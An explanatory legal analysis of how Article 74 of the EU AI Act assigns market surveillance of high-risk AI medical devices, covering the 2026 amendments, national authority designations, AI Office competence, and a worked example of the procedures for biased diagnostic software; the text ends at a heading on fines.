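# Who supervises AI medical devices under Article 74 of the EU AI Act

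## When does the AI Act apply to a medical device, and could that change?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, and places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Article 74 covers market surveillance, the checking of products already on sale. Article 74(3) assigns high-risk AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products, which for medical devices normally means the national medical device authority. The rule applies to a medical device only if its AI is high-risk, which depends mostly on older legislation.

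That legislation consists of two regulations. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) has applied since May 2021 and covers products from sticking plasters and wheelchairs to pacemakers and medical apps. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746) has applied since May 2022 and covers tests on samples from the body, such as HIV tests. Both sort devices into four risk classes, which are I, IIa, IIb and III under the MDR and A to D under the IVDR. An AI medical device is one that is, or contains, an AI system. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. A typical example is software that flags suspected tumours on scans.

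For most devices above the lowest class, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. In December 2025 the European Commission counted 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. Article 74 concerns a different kind of body, the market surveillance authority, which is a national public body that can order a product corrected, withdrawn or recalled once it is on the market. Whether a device needs a notified body's assessment helps determine whether its AI is high-risk.

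### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The MDR and IVDR are both on that list. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, which a notified body carries out for medical devices.

The main guidance for devices is the MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025). Two groups of member state representatives endorsed it jointly: the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which coordinates the device rules, and the AI Board, which does the same for the AI Act. The FAQ is not legally binding. It applies the two conditions class by class, in a list that it describes as non-exhaustive:

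| Device | Notified body involved? | Article 6(1) conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, not sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | No | No |
| MDR class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
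| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house devices under Article 5(5) MDR/IVDR | No | No |

The two columns match in every row. A class IIa device, which counts as low to medium risk under the MDR, can therefore be high-risk under the AI Act. An algorithm that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption is not high-risk, however much depends on its output. A high-risk label under the AI Act does not move a device into a higher MDR or IVDR class.

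Parts of the AI Act still apply to a device with a "no" in the table. The bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50 apply regardless of device class. A device can also be high-risk through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

The table also assumes that the first condition is met, and that condition has since become narrower. Software that is itself a medical device meets it, but AI built into a larger device has to be a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of that term. A component still qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property, but it now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. According to recital 7,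 AI that serves only user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience does not meet this test.

An AI feature that only shortens a scanner's examinations has no safety function under the new test, whatever the scanner's risk class. But it is still a safety component if a fault in it could endanger the patient, because the other part of the definition remains. Many faults in medical devices can hurt someone, so the new test may narrow the definition less than the recital suggests.

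### The dates, and the devices already on the market

Article 74, the supervisory rule, has applied since 2 August 2026. The classification rule in Article 6(1) and the high-risk duties will not apply to devices until 2 August 2028, so no device is yet high-risk under Article 6(1).

The original date for AI in regulated products was 2 August 2027, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The Commission wanted the new start date to depend on a condition, but the legislators chose fixed dates. According to the recitals to the amending regulation, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national governance and conformity assessment frameworks were late. The duties for high-risk uses under Annex III start on 2 December 2027, eight months before the new date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some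 medical devices may fall under Annex III, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* points out, and the earlier date would then apply to them.

When the duties start to apply in August 2028, device models already on the market will stay exempt under Article 111(2) until their design changes significantly. According to a recital to the AI Act, such a change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider is whoever develops the system and places it on the market, normally the device manufacturer. An older device never went through an AI Act assessment, so it is not obvious which changes would count as planned. Manufacturers update software often, and authorities will probably have to settle this case by case.

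### Section A, Section B and the exception for machinery

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. AI in products covered by Section A laws, which include the MDR and IVDR, falls directly under the AI Act as well as the product's own law. Section B originally covered vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment. The AI Act applies to AI in Section B products almost only through the product's own law, once the EU has added AI requirements to that law.

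On 26 March 2026, during the negotiations on the amending regulation, the European Parliament voted to move the Section A laws, including those on medical devices, to Section B, by a large majority according to Medical Device Network. On 7 May, Parliament and the Council, where the member state governments sit, agreed to move machinery but keep medical devices in Section A. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, the deal fully exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act and lets the Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation.

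MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a newsletter item from the device industry's trade association, attributes the different treatment of machinery and devices to sustained pressure from Germany on behalf of industrial AI. Taylor Wessing attributed the outcome for devices to the horizontal nature of the AI Act, the idea that one set of rules should cover AI in every sector. That principle applies equally to machinery, so the political explanation seems more likely. Devices also had another bill in progress that could make the same change.

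Article 2(13) allows duplicated duties for medical devices to be reduced one at a time. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two conditions. A Section A law must already provide equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and the limitation must not lower the AI Act's overall level of protection. If both conditions are met, the Commission may limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which range from risk management and data governance to human oversight and quality management. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that specify the systems, the duties and the extent of each limitation.

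Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers (those who use a system under their own authority, such as hospitals), is outside that range, and so is Article 74. The delegated acts can therefore reduce what a manufacturer has to do, but they cannot change who supervises it.

### The device reform proposal

The other bill predates the May deal. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), numbered COM(2025) 1023 and published in December 2025, would broadly revise the MDR and IVDR to cut costs and delays in certification. Article 4 would move the two regulations from Section A of Annex I to Section B. This change would apply as soon as the new regulation enters into force, while most of the reform would apply six months later.

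The Commission expected Parliament and the Council to adopt the reform in the second quarter of 2027. Devices would then leave Section A about a year before the high-risk duties were due to apply to them, so those duties in their present form would never take effect for devices. The Article 2(13) acts, due in the same months, would also lose their purpose for devices, because that article applies only to Section A laws.

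The amending regulation will not make the move to Section B, but the device reform is a separate legislative procedure and is still under way. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's conclusion from the May deal, that the move "will therefore not be implemented", so far holds only for the amending regulation.

Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes. In a press release the same day, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. RAPS's summary and this criticism suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B in some form, but only the committee's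 adopted text can confirm this.

No plenary vote had been reported by 5 December 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December, but the headline could refer to either the committee's vote or a later one by the full chamber. The Council's position is less clear. In July member states were still examining the proposal, according to the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). The Council agreed in May to leave devices in Section A, but that was part of a wider deal and does not bind it on this proposal.

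Other parts of the reform could shrink the high-risk group even if the Annex I clause were dropped. The Commission proposes that sterile class A diagnostics no longer need a notified body, which would change one "yes" in the table above to a "no". In *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, Al-Faruque (2026) reported from an industry conference that the reform would also change how device software is classified. Any software moved to a class that doesn't require a notified body would also no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1).

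### What would be left of the AI Act

Article 2(2) lists what still applies to high-risk AI in Section B products. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text the list is short:

- Article 6(1), the classification rule itself
- Article 60a, on testing in real-world conditions
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend other EU laws and contain the transitional and review clauses
- Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments), but only so far as the product law has taken over the AI Act's high-risk requirements

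Article 74(3) is not on the list, so medical device authorities would still supervise devices under the MDR and IVDR, but would no longer act as market surveillance authorities under the AI Act. The list also leaves out the requirements for high-risk systems and the deployer duties in Article 26.

The devices would still be classed as high-risk because Article 6(1) survives. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised Parliament's March version of the same change for this reason, objecting that AI devices would still be called high-risk without any meaningful high-risk obligations. Article 2(2) also limits the Act's application only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). Read literally, this would oddly exempt a class III implant with AI as a safety component from the transparency duties in Article 50 but leave a simple class I app subject to them.

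### The dispute over the move

The industry argues that the AI Act duplicates existing requirements. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that develops AI software to detect cancer in pathology samples. The MDR already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety over the whole life cycle. The association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat that work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check". On this view, the risk to the patient cannot be separated from the device, and Section B means the same oversight under one law. Some people other than manufacturers also want a simpler framework. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports a similar call from a panel at a regulatory conference.

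The joint MDCG guidance disputes part of this, stating that the MDR and IVDR cover the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. For instance, the AI Act adds requirements for automatic logging over the system's lifetime and for examining training data for bias. Manufacturers can already avoid some of the duplication by adding the AI Act documentation to their existing MDR files and keeping a single set of technical documentation for both laws. Article 2(13) is meant to remove more of it. MedTech Europe still considers the parallel requirements a main shortcoming of the May deal, and nobody will know how much relief the delegated acts will bring until they appear.

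The German Medical Association (2026) makes the most detailed case against the move, although it supports the reform's aims and welcomes most of its measures. Its objection concerns deployers, the people who use the device. Article 26 of the AI Act requires them to assign human oversight, control the input data, monitor the system and report incidents. The MDR has no concept of a deployer and so no such duties. The duplication argument therefore does not apply to these requirements. The association argues that doctors must be able to disregard, override or stop the system, because they answer for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment.

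Defenders of the proposal can reply that it replaces the AI Act's requirements rather than just dropping them. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission add safety requirements for emerging technologies. Article 5(8) would require the Commission to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems whenever it wrote rules for AI devices. Notified bodies that assess such devices would also have to meet certain AI Act standards, according to Gleiss Lutz. The German Medical Association finds the wording too weak, since the Commission could take a requirement into account and still dilute it. It wants the text to say "include" instead and to name human oversight and deployer duties. The objection about deployers is hard to answer because Article 5(8) refers only to the requirements for the systems themselves, and the deployer duties are in a different part of the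 AI Act.

The association also fears a period in which the AI Act no longer covers devices and the new device rules do not yet exist. If the reform passes in 2027, patients would at first lose no existing protection, because the high-risk duties are not due until August 2028. A gap would open on that date if the Commission had not finished its replacement rules, and Article 5(7), which empowers it to write them, sets no deadline. The association therefore asks that the move, if it goes ahead, not take effect until the new rules for AI devices are in force.

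## Which authority supervises an AI medical device?

As long as devices stay in Section A, a high-risk AI medical device normally has the same supervisor under the AI Act as under device law. Under the first subparagraph of Article 74(3), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the market surveillance authority is the body that already has that role under the product's own law. The MDR and IVDR already require every member state to have an authority for devices, so the AI Act gives an existing body an additional task.

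The derogation in the second subparagraph lets a member state designate "another relevant authority" instead, "in appropriate circumstances", provided it ensures coordination with the authority for the product law. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* that neither the article nor the recitals explain which circumstances are appropriate. A government that prefers a central AI regulator is therefore fairly free to designate one, and coordination is the only firm condition. The derogation doesn't change supervision under the MDR, so the device authority would still supervise the product as a device, and the manufacturer would answer to a second authority for the AI.

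### Why device authorities, and whether they have the capacity

In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission already wanted to avoid duplicating authorities. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou add that a specialised authority can presumably enforce in a more targeted way, and that relying on existing bodies could save resources. A single authority is also practical for medical devices because it can read the one set of documentation that manufacturers may keep for both the AI Act and medical device law.

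The main worry is that these authorities know too little about AI. The commentary cites the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who warned that authorities used to product safety might take an "oversimplified view" of how AI systems work. A device authority knows how to judge whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours. But the AI Act also sets requirements on bias, unpredictable model behaviour and attacks by third parties, and device inspectors are probably less used to examining training data for bias.

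Under Article 70(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 70*, member states must give their authorities adequate money, infrastructure and technical resources, and enough permanently available staff. The article does not specify how many staff are enough. In Germany, the Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which reviews the costs of federal bills, reported estimated yearly costs of about €15.9 million for the federal administration and €33.1 million for the Länder, the federal states. These figures cover all sectors, not just medical devices. The estimated one-off costs were about €4 million for the federal administration but only €28,000 for the Länder, implying that the states need almost no initial investment, which seems optimistic if their inspectors first have to learn how to examine AI.

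### Germany keeps its device authorities

Germany considered the derogation and decided against it. Its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), was published in the federal law gazette on 28 July 2026. The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, the AI market surveillance authority unless another provision names a different one. Under Section 2(2), the federal or state authorities that already supervise products under Section A laws also enforce the AI Act for those products. For medical devices, these are mostly state authorities.

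In March 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, called for section 2(2) to be deleted and the derogation to be used. It argued that the bill encouraged duplicate structures at federal and state level and that the principle of "one authority, one product" was misguided here (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). The final law nevertheless kept the provision. Both sides were trying to avoid duplication: with central supervision, sixteen states do not each have to build up AI expertise, while sectoral supervision keeps manufacturers from having to deal with a second authority.

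The law gives the states some help through a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre supports other authorities with expertise in complex decisions, provides training as needed and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in every sector. This partly addresses the worry about expertise, but authorities have to request the support, and the centre cannot overrule them.

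### Ireland and the other member states

Ireland also follows the default. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) designate existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* names the Health Products Regulatory Authority (HPRA) for medical and health AI, including medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. The HPRA is also the notifying authority in this field, which means that it designates and monitors notified bodies. According to Forvis Mazars' *Who is going to regulate AI in Ireland?*, it already supervises devices with AI components under the MDR and IVDR, so manufacturers will deal with a regulator they know. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) has since added a national AI office and set out general obligations for the sectoral authorities.

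Finland has also given its medicines agency a role in AI market surveillance, and the Swedish government has proposed doing the same, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks national implementation.

It is unclear whether any country has used the derogation for medical devices. Cyprus and Hungary are the most likely candidates because the institute's overview lists a single market surveillance authority for each, the Commissioner of Communications in Cyprus and the Minister for Enterprise Development in Hungary. If those designations cover medical devices, they must rely on the derogation. But the overview's description of the German bill mentioned the Bundesnetzagentur and not the product authorities, so a country with only one listed authority may still have others that supervise devices.

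Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. By 17 June 2026, on the institute's count, nine had designated both market surveillance and notifying authorities, twelve had done so in part and six had designated none. Germany's law brings the number with both to at least ten. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, three of them provisional. It left out Finland, even though Finland's law had been in force since January.

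The law firm CMS gives a much larger number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, and warns that each authority could interpret the AI Act differently. Its figure appears to come from the Commission's lists of authorities for all harmonised products, including some that are not in Annex I, such as crystal glass and textile labelling. The number of authorities that will supervise AI under product law is therefore probably much smaller.

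A government's delay in designating an authority matters less for medical devices than for other AI, because Article 74(3) makes the device authority the supervisor by default. The government must still pass national rules on penalties, and without them the authority may be unable to fine anyone.

### Devices that are not high-risk

Article 74(3) covers only high-risk systems, so it excludes most devices in the lowest classes. Until August 2028, it also excludes almost all other devices. The AI Act's bans and transparency duties still apply to the excluded devices.

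Since August 2026, the provider of a class I app with a chatbot has had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The device authority supervises the app under the MDR, but Article 74(3) does not make that authority responsible for enforcing this duty.

Some authority is still responsible, because Article 74(1) applies the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020) to all AI systems, and every member state must appoint at least one authority for the AI Act. Recital 156 of the Act says these authorities may act against any AI system that presents a risk, even one without specific obligations. Where Article 74(3) does not determine which authority is responsible, national law must, and the answer differs between countries.

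Germany has closed the gap with Section 2(2) of its law, which covers all AI systems connected with Section A products, whether high-risk or not. The device authority therefore also checks the chatbot in the class I app. The Bundesrat noticed that this went further than Article 74(3). It objected that the Länder would need additional expertise to enforce the bans and asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to take on that task, again without success.

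An app that would have one supervisor in Germany may have two in Spain. Under the draft Spanish bill that CMS describes, the national AI agency would enforce the transparency duties for all AI systems, as well as most of the bans.

The gap probably matters more for the transparency duties than for the bans, since few medical devices come close to a prohibited practice. The newest ban, on AI that generates intimate images without consent, applies from 2 December 2026. A recital to the amending regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union clarifies that the ban does not cover medical applications such as mammograms if the patient has explicitly consented.

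Article 74(3) could apply to some devices before August 2028. It refers to high-risk systems "related to" Section A products and does not specify how they became high-risk. From December 2027, the device authority would therefore supervise devices that are high-risk through Annex III, such as emergency triage tools.

### When the AI Office is responsible instead

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products, and some of the AI systems based on them. Under the original AI Act, these included systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, with no exception for regulated products. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office's competence exclusive and extended it to systems whose model was developed by another company in the provider's group, but added several exceptions.

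One of them, Article 75(1)(a)(i), covers AI systems related to products under the laws in Annex I. According to recital 31 of the amending regulation, national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, particularly where sectoral supervision exists.

Suppose a company develops its own general-purpose model and uses it to build a class IIa device that drafts findings from X-rays. Under the exception, the national device authority supervises the device from August 2028, and the AI Office supervises only the model. Without the exception, the AI Office would also supervise the device, because the same company makes both. If a flaw in the model causes the device to report findings that are not in the X-ray, the two authorities will have to work together.

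The exception also covers systems that are not high-risk, so a class I app built on the company's own model stays under national supervision. But it applies only to medical devices, and software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The AI Office would normally still supervise the same company's general chatbot, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

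Article 75(1)(b) has no such exception. It gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act because of its size.

Suppose a designated search engine adds a symptom checker that is intended for diagnosis by its operator and qualifies as a class IIa device. Article 74(3) gives supervision under the AI Act to the device authority, while Article 75(1)(b) gives it to the AI Office. The AI Office has the better claim because the 2026 text is newer and describes the Office's competence as exclusive, and because the legislators wrote an exception for Annex I products into point (a) but not into point (b). The reasoning in recital 31 about sectoral supervision would also fit this case, so the omission may be an oversight, but the wording leaves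 little room to correct it by interpretation.

The device authority would still supervise the symptom checker under the MDR, so the product would have two supervisors, which Article 74(3) was meant to prevent. Responsibility would be split even before the product was sold, because Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the AI Act assessment of high-risk systems under its supervision that need a third-party assessment. The Commission would have to entrust that assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf, while the MDR assessment would follow the usual procedure.

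How often this happens depends partly on what "integrated" means. A medical app that people only download from a very large app store is probably not integrated into the store, since recital 32 refers to systems embedded in a platform.

National authorities keep some influence over systems the AI Office supervises. A national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office must respond within four months with its plans or its reasons for not acting. The AI Office must also notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market or withdraws it. Hospitals and other deployers of these systems stay under national supervision unless they are also the provider or belong to the same company group as the provider.

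### How the authorities coordinate

Each country must name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact under Article 70(2). In Germany this is the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards enquiries from the AI Office, other countries and the public to the responsible authority. It also runs a central complaints office, so a patient with a complaint about an AI device doesn't have to work out which state authority is in charge. The office must tell complainants which authority has received their case.

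Two other provisions concern coordination within a country. Under Article 70(8), an AI authority giving a company guidance or advice on a product covered by other EU law must first consult the authorities for that law "as appropriate". This duty does not extend to enforcement decisions. Article 74(10) requires member states to facilitate coordination between AI Act authorities and those responsible for other relevant EU law, but lets each state choose how. Germany's law, for example, allows for a joint federal and state committee on AI. Both provisions matter more where a country has used the derogation, since they add little when the same authority supervises a device under both laws.

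Article 74(11) allows national authorities and the Commission to propose joint investigations, which the AI Office helps coordinate. It covers only categories of high-risk AI that present a serious risk in at least two member states, so it will be of no use for most devices before August 2028. The authorities can still cooperate under device law.

One of the AI Board's two standing subgroups is for market surveillance authorities and serves as the "administrative cooperation group" for AI. National authorities for a product sector use such groups to exchange experience under the Market Surveillance Regulation. Device authorities already meet in the MDCG, so they now have two European networks to follow. The main joint product of the Board and the MDCG is the 2025 FAQ, which predates the 2026 amendment and so does not cover the new dates, the narrower definition of a safety component or the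 new division of work with the AI Office.

Neither group can order a device off the market, fine a manufacturer or instruct a national authority. When one country objects to another's measure under the AI Act, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, unless device law already provides an equivalent procedure. The Court of Justice of the EU would ultimately settle a dispute over which authority is competent, such as the one over the symptom checker.

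## What can the authority demand, order and fine?

The national authority gets its powers over an AI medical device from the AI Act, the Market Surveillance Regulation (2019/1020) and device law. The AI Act gives it the widest access to information, but it will usually have to follow the procedure in device law when it orders a correction or a recall.

### What the authority can demand

The general powers are in Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation. The authority can:

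- require documents, specifications and data, including access to embedded software where it needs this to assess compliance
- inspect premises without notice and open investigations on its own initiative
- acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them
- order a company to end a breach and, if the company fails to do so, restrict, withdraw or recall the product
- impose penalties
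- require the removal of online content about a product, or a warning to users, if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk

Article 74(5) allows authorities to carry out inspections and sampling remotely. This suits medical software, which often runs on the manufacturer's servers. Under the MDR, authorities may also confiscate, destroy or disable devices that present an unacceptable risk.

Under Article 74(12), as published on the European Commission's page, providers of high-risk systems must give the authority full access to their documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its tasks require. An inspector can use these data to find out whether the developers left a group of patients out of the training, or trained the system on that group but never tested it on them.

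Under Article 74(13), the authority can access source code only on a reasoned request and if two conditions are met. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

This restriction may not hinder the authority much when the device uses a neural network. The code mostly describes how the developers built and trained the network, while its behaviour depends on the numerical parameters it learned. Article 74 doesn't mention those parameters, but the authority could argue that they are part of the embedded software. Either way, it can test the device from the outside.

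If a device runs on another company's general-purpose model, the manufacturer may not have the information the authority needs. If the authority cannot finish its investigation without it, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3). The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. Article 78 (also in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text) limits all these requests to strictly necessary data, which the authority must protect and later delete.

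### Whose procedure applies

Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act set out how authorities deal with AI systems that present a risk or break the rules. Under Article 74(4), these articles do not apply to products under Section A laws if the product law already has procedures that ensure an equivalent level of protection and have the same objective. The authority then follows the product law. The AI Act does not list the laws that qualify, so the authority has to judge this itself, subject to review by the courts.

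Only those five articles give way. The authority can therefore use the AI Act to obtain the training data and the MDR to order the recall. The two sets of procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Trigger | Time limits | Commission's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 79 and 81 | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, plus a breach of the AI Act | Correction within 15 working days at most; objections within three months | Decides disputes within six months |
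| MDR, Articles 94 to 96 | Unacceptable risk to health, safety or other aspects of public health | Correction within a "reasonable period"; objections within two months | May decide disputes; the measure stands if it has not decided after eight months |
| AI Act, Article 82 | High-risk system that complies but still presents a risk | Set by the authority | Decides whether the measure is justified, with no deadline |
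| MDR, Article 98 | Potential health risk, with no breach needed | None for the measure | May decide within six months; silence counts as approval |
| AI Act, Article 83 | Formal breach, such as a missing CE marking | Set by the authority | None at first |
| MDR, Article 97 | Breach of the MDR without an unacceptable risk | "Reasonable period" | None in individual cases |

For risks to health, the MDR procedures look equivalent to those in the AI Act. They lead to the same measures and can also extend a national measure to the whole EU. The IVDR has corresponding procedures for diagnostics. However, device law has no counterpart to Article 80 of the AI Act, which deals with providers who wrongly claim that a system for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk. Article 80 would presumably still apply to devices with a listed use.

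### A worked case: software that misses nodules in women

Suppose a company launches class IIa software in 2029, after the high-risk duties have started to apply. The software flags possible lung nodules on CT scans and, according to its instructions, finds 90% of them. A hospital checks its own results and discovers that the software found 92% of nodules in men but only 78% in women.

The hospital's figures are enough for the authority to act. Article 94 of the MDR requires the authority to evaluate a device when incident reports, market checks or "other information" give it reason to believe that the device may present an unacceptable risk or breaches the MDR. A patient could also have raised the problem. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, these authorities accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the AI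 Act.

The manufacturer has to cooperate during the evaluation. The MDR requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. The authority uses Article 74(12) to obtain the test data and finds that six out of every seven nodules in it came from men. The 90% could therefore be correct as an average and still mislead a doctor treating a woman. The imbalance also suggests that the manufacturer did not properly examine its data for bias, which the AI Act requires.

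Bias by sex is easy to check for because hospitals record patients' sex. Checking for bias against an ethnic minority would require processing data on ethnic origin, which EU law normally restricts. According to Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, may now exceptionally process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. As a deployer, the hospital could therefore check for the bias itself.

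The authority concludes that the risk to women is unacceptable. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first hear the manufacturer. It then orders corrective action under Article 95, with a clearly defined and reasonable deadline. A sensible order might require the manufacturer to warn hospitals immediately and retrain the model within some months. Under the AI Act's procedure, the manufacturer would have had at most 15 working days, which is enough to warn hospitals but hardly enough to retrain and revalidate a model.

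The authority must report its findings and its order without delay to the Commission, the other member states and the notified body that certified the software. The manufacturer has to correct the software everywhere in the EU, not just in the authority's own country.

If the manufacturer doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the software on its national market and again notify the others. They have two months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and every member state must take corresponding action. If someone objects, the Commission may decide whether the measure is justified. If it hasn't decided within eight months of the notification, the measure also counts as justified. Hospitals in other countries could therefore keep using the software for months unless their own authorities act sooner.

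A withdrawal only stops further supply, while a recall applies to software that hospitals have already installed. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system, but the MDR's covers only returning the device, which is hard to apply to software. An authority using the MDR procedure would therefore do well to state in its order that hospitals must stop using the software. The authority must lift the measure as soon as the manufacturer shows that it has fixed the fault.

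### A breach of fundamental rights without harm to health

Medical AI can be biased without causing a missed diagnosis. *The Renewed EU Legal Framework for Medical AI* (Palmieri, 2024) gives the example of appointment-scheduling systems that discriminate in access to care. Scheduling software is often not a medical device, but a device can have a similar fault. Suppose the nodule software is equally accurate for everyone but also sorts the radiologists' worklist and places patients from one ethnic group lower for no medical reason. Radiologists still read every scan within the recommended time, so there is no clear harm to anyone's health.

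The MDR procedure fits this case poorly because it covers risks to health and breaches of the MDR itself. If it nevertheless counts as "equivalent" under Article 74(4), the AI Act's procedure still does not apply, and the authority may have no EU procedure for the breach it has found.

There are still reasons to treat the MDR as equivalent. Article 74(4) is about procedures, and the MDR's have much the same stages and measures as the AI Act's. Section A consists of safety laws for products such as toys and lifts, which are not written to protect fundamental rights in general. If that gap ruled out equivalence, Article 74(4) would hardly ever apply. A single procedure also spares the manufacturer parallel cases with different deadlines. This is in line with recital 4 of the 2026 amending regulation, under which authorities should avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement. An authority could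 even try to stretch the MDR's wording by arguing that a device which always puts one group last affects "other aspects of the protection of public health".

But Article 74(4) requires an equivalent level of protection as well as the same objective. Article 79(1) covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety (European Commission, *Article 79*). Recital 157 also calls for a specific procedure against systems that present a risk to health, safety and fundamental rights (Springlex, 2024). A procedure that the authority cannot start offers no protection. Article 74(4) still has a use under this reading, because the authority can judge equivalence by the type of risk and use the MDR for health and the AI Act for rights.

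The AI Act's own procedure therefore probably applies again in the worklist case, although only the Court of Justice can settle this. The authority would check the software against the AI Act, cooperate with the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the software complied with the AI Act but endangered those rights, the authority could still demand changes under Article 82.

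If the courts took the opposite view, the authority could still use its general powers under the Market Surveillance Regulation to order a correction in its own country, but it would not have the AI Act's mechanism for extending the measure to other countries.

The software that misses nodules in women raises both kinds of risk and could in theory need both procedures, but an order under the MDR to fix its accuracy would probably remove the discrimination too.

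### How rights bodies obtain documents

A device authority may know little about discrimination law, but Article 77 of the AI Act gives the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights access to information. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists data protection, equal treatment, child protection and consumer protection among their fields.

The original Article 77, as quoted in *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2024), covered only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It would have been of little use for medical devices, because most AI devices are high-risk through product law instead. The 2026 amendment removed the Annex III limit. An equality body looking into the worklist can now request any information or documentation created or maintained under the AI Act if it needs this for its mandate.

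The request goes to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay. If the authority doesn't have the documents, it must request them, where necessary, from the manufacturer or the hospital. If the documents don't show whether the software discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system, and the authority must closely involve the equality body in them.

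Under this arrangement, rights bodies have to go through the device authority. The law sets no fixed number of days for a reply, so an overworked authority could slow down an equality body's investigation. Recital 36 of the EU's amending regulation reduces this problem by confirming that rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly. Article 77 itself does not let them order a correction or recall. That decision remains with the market surveillance authority.

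### Fines under the AI Act

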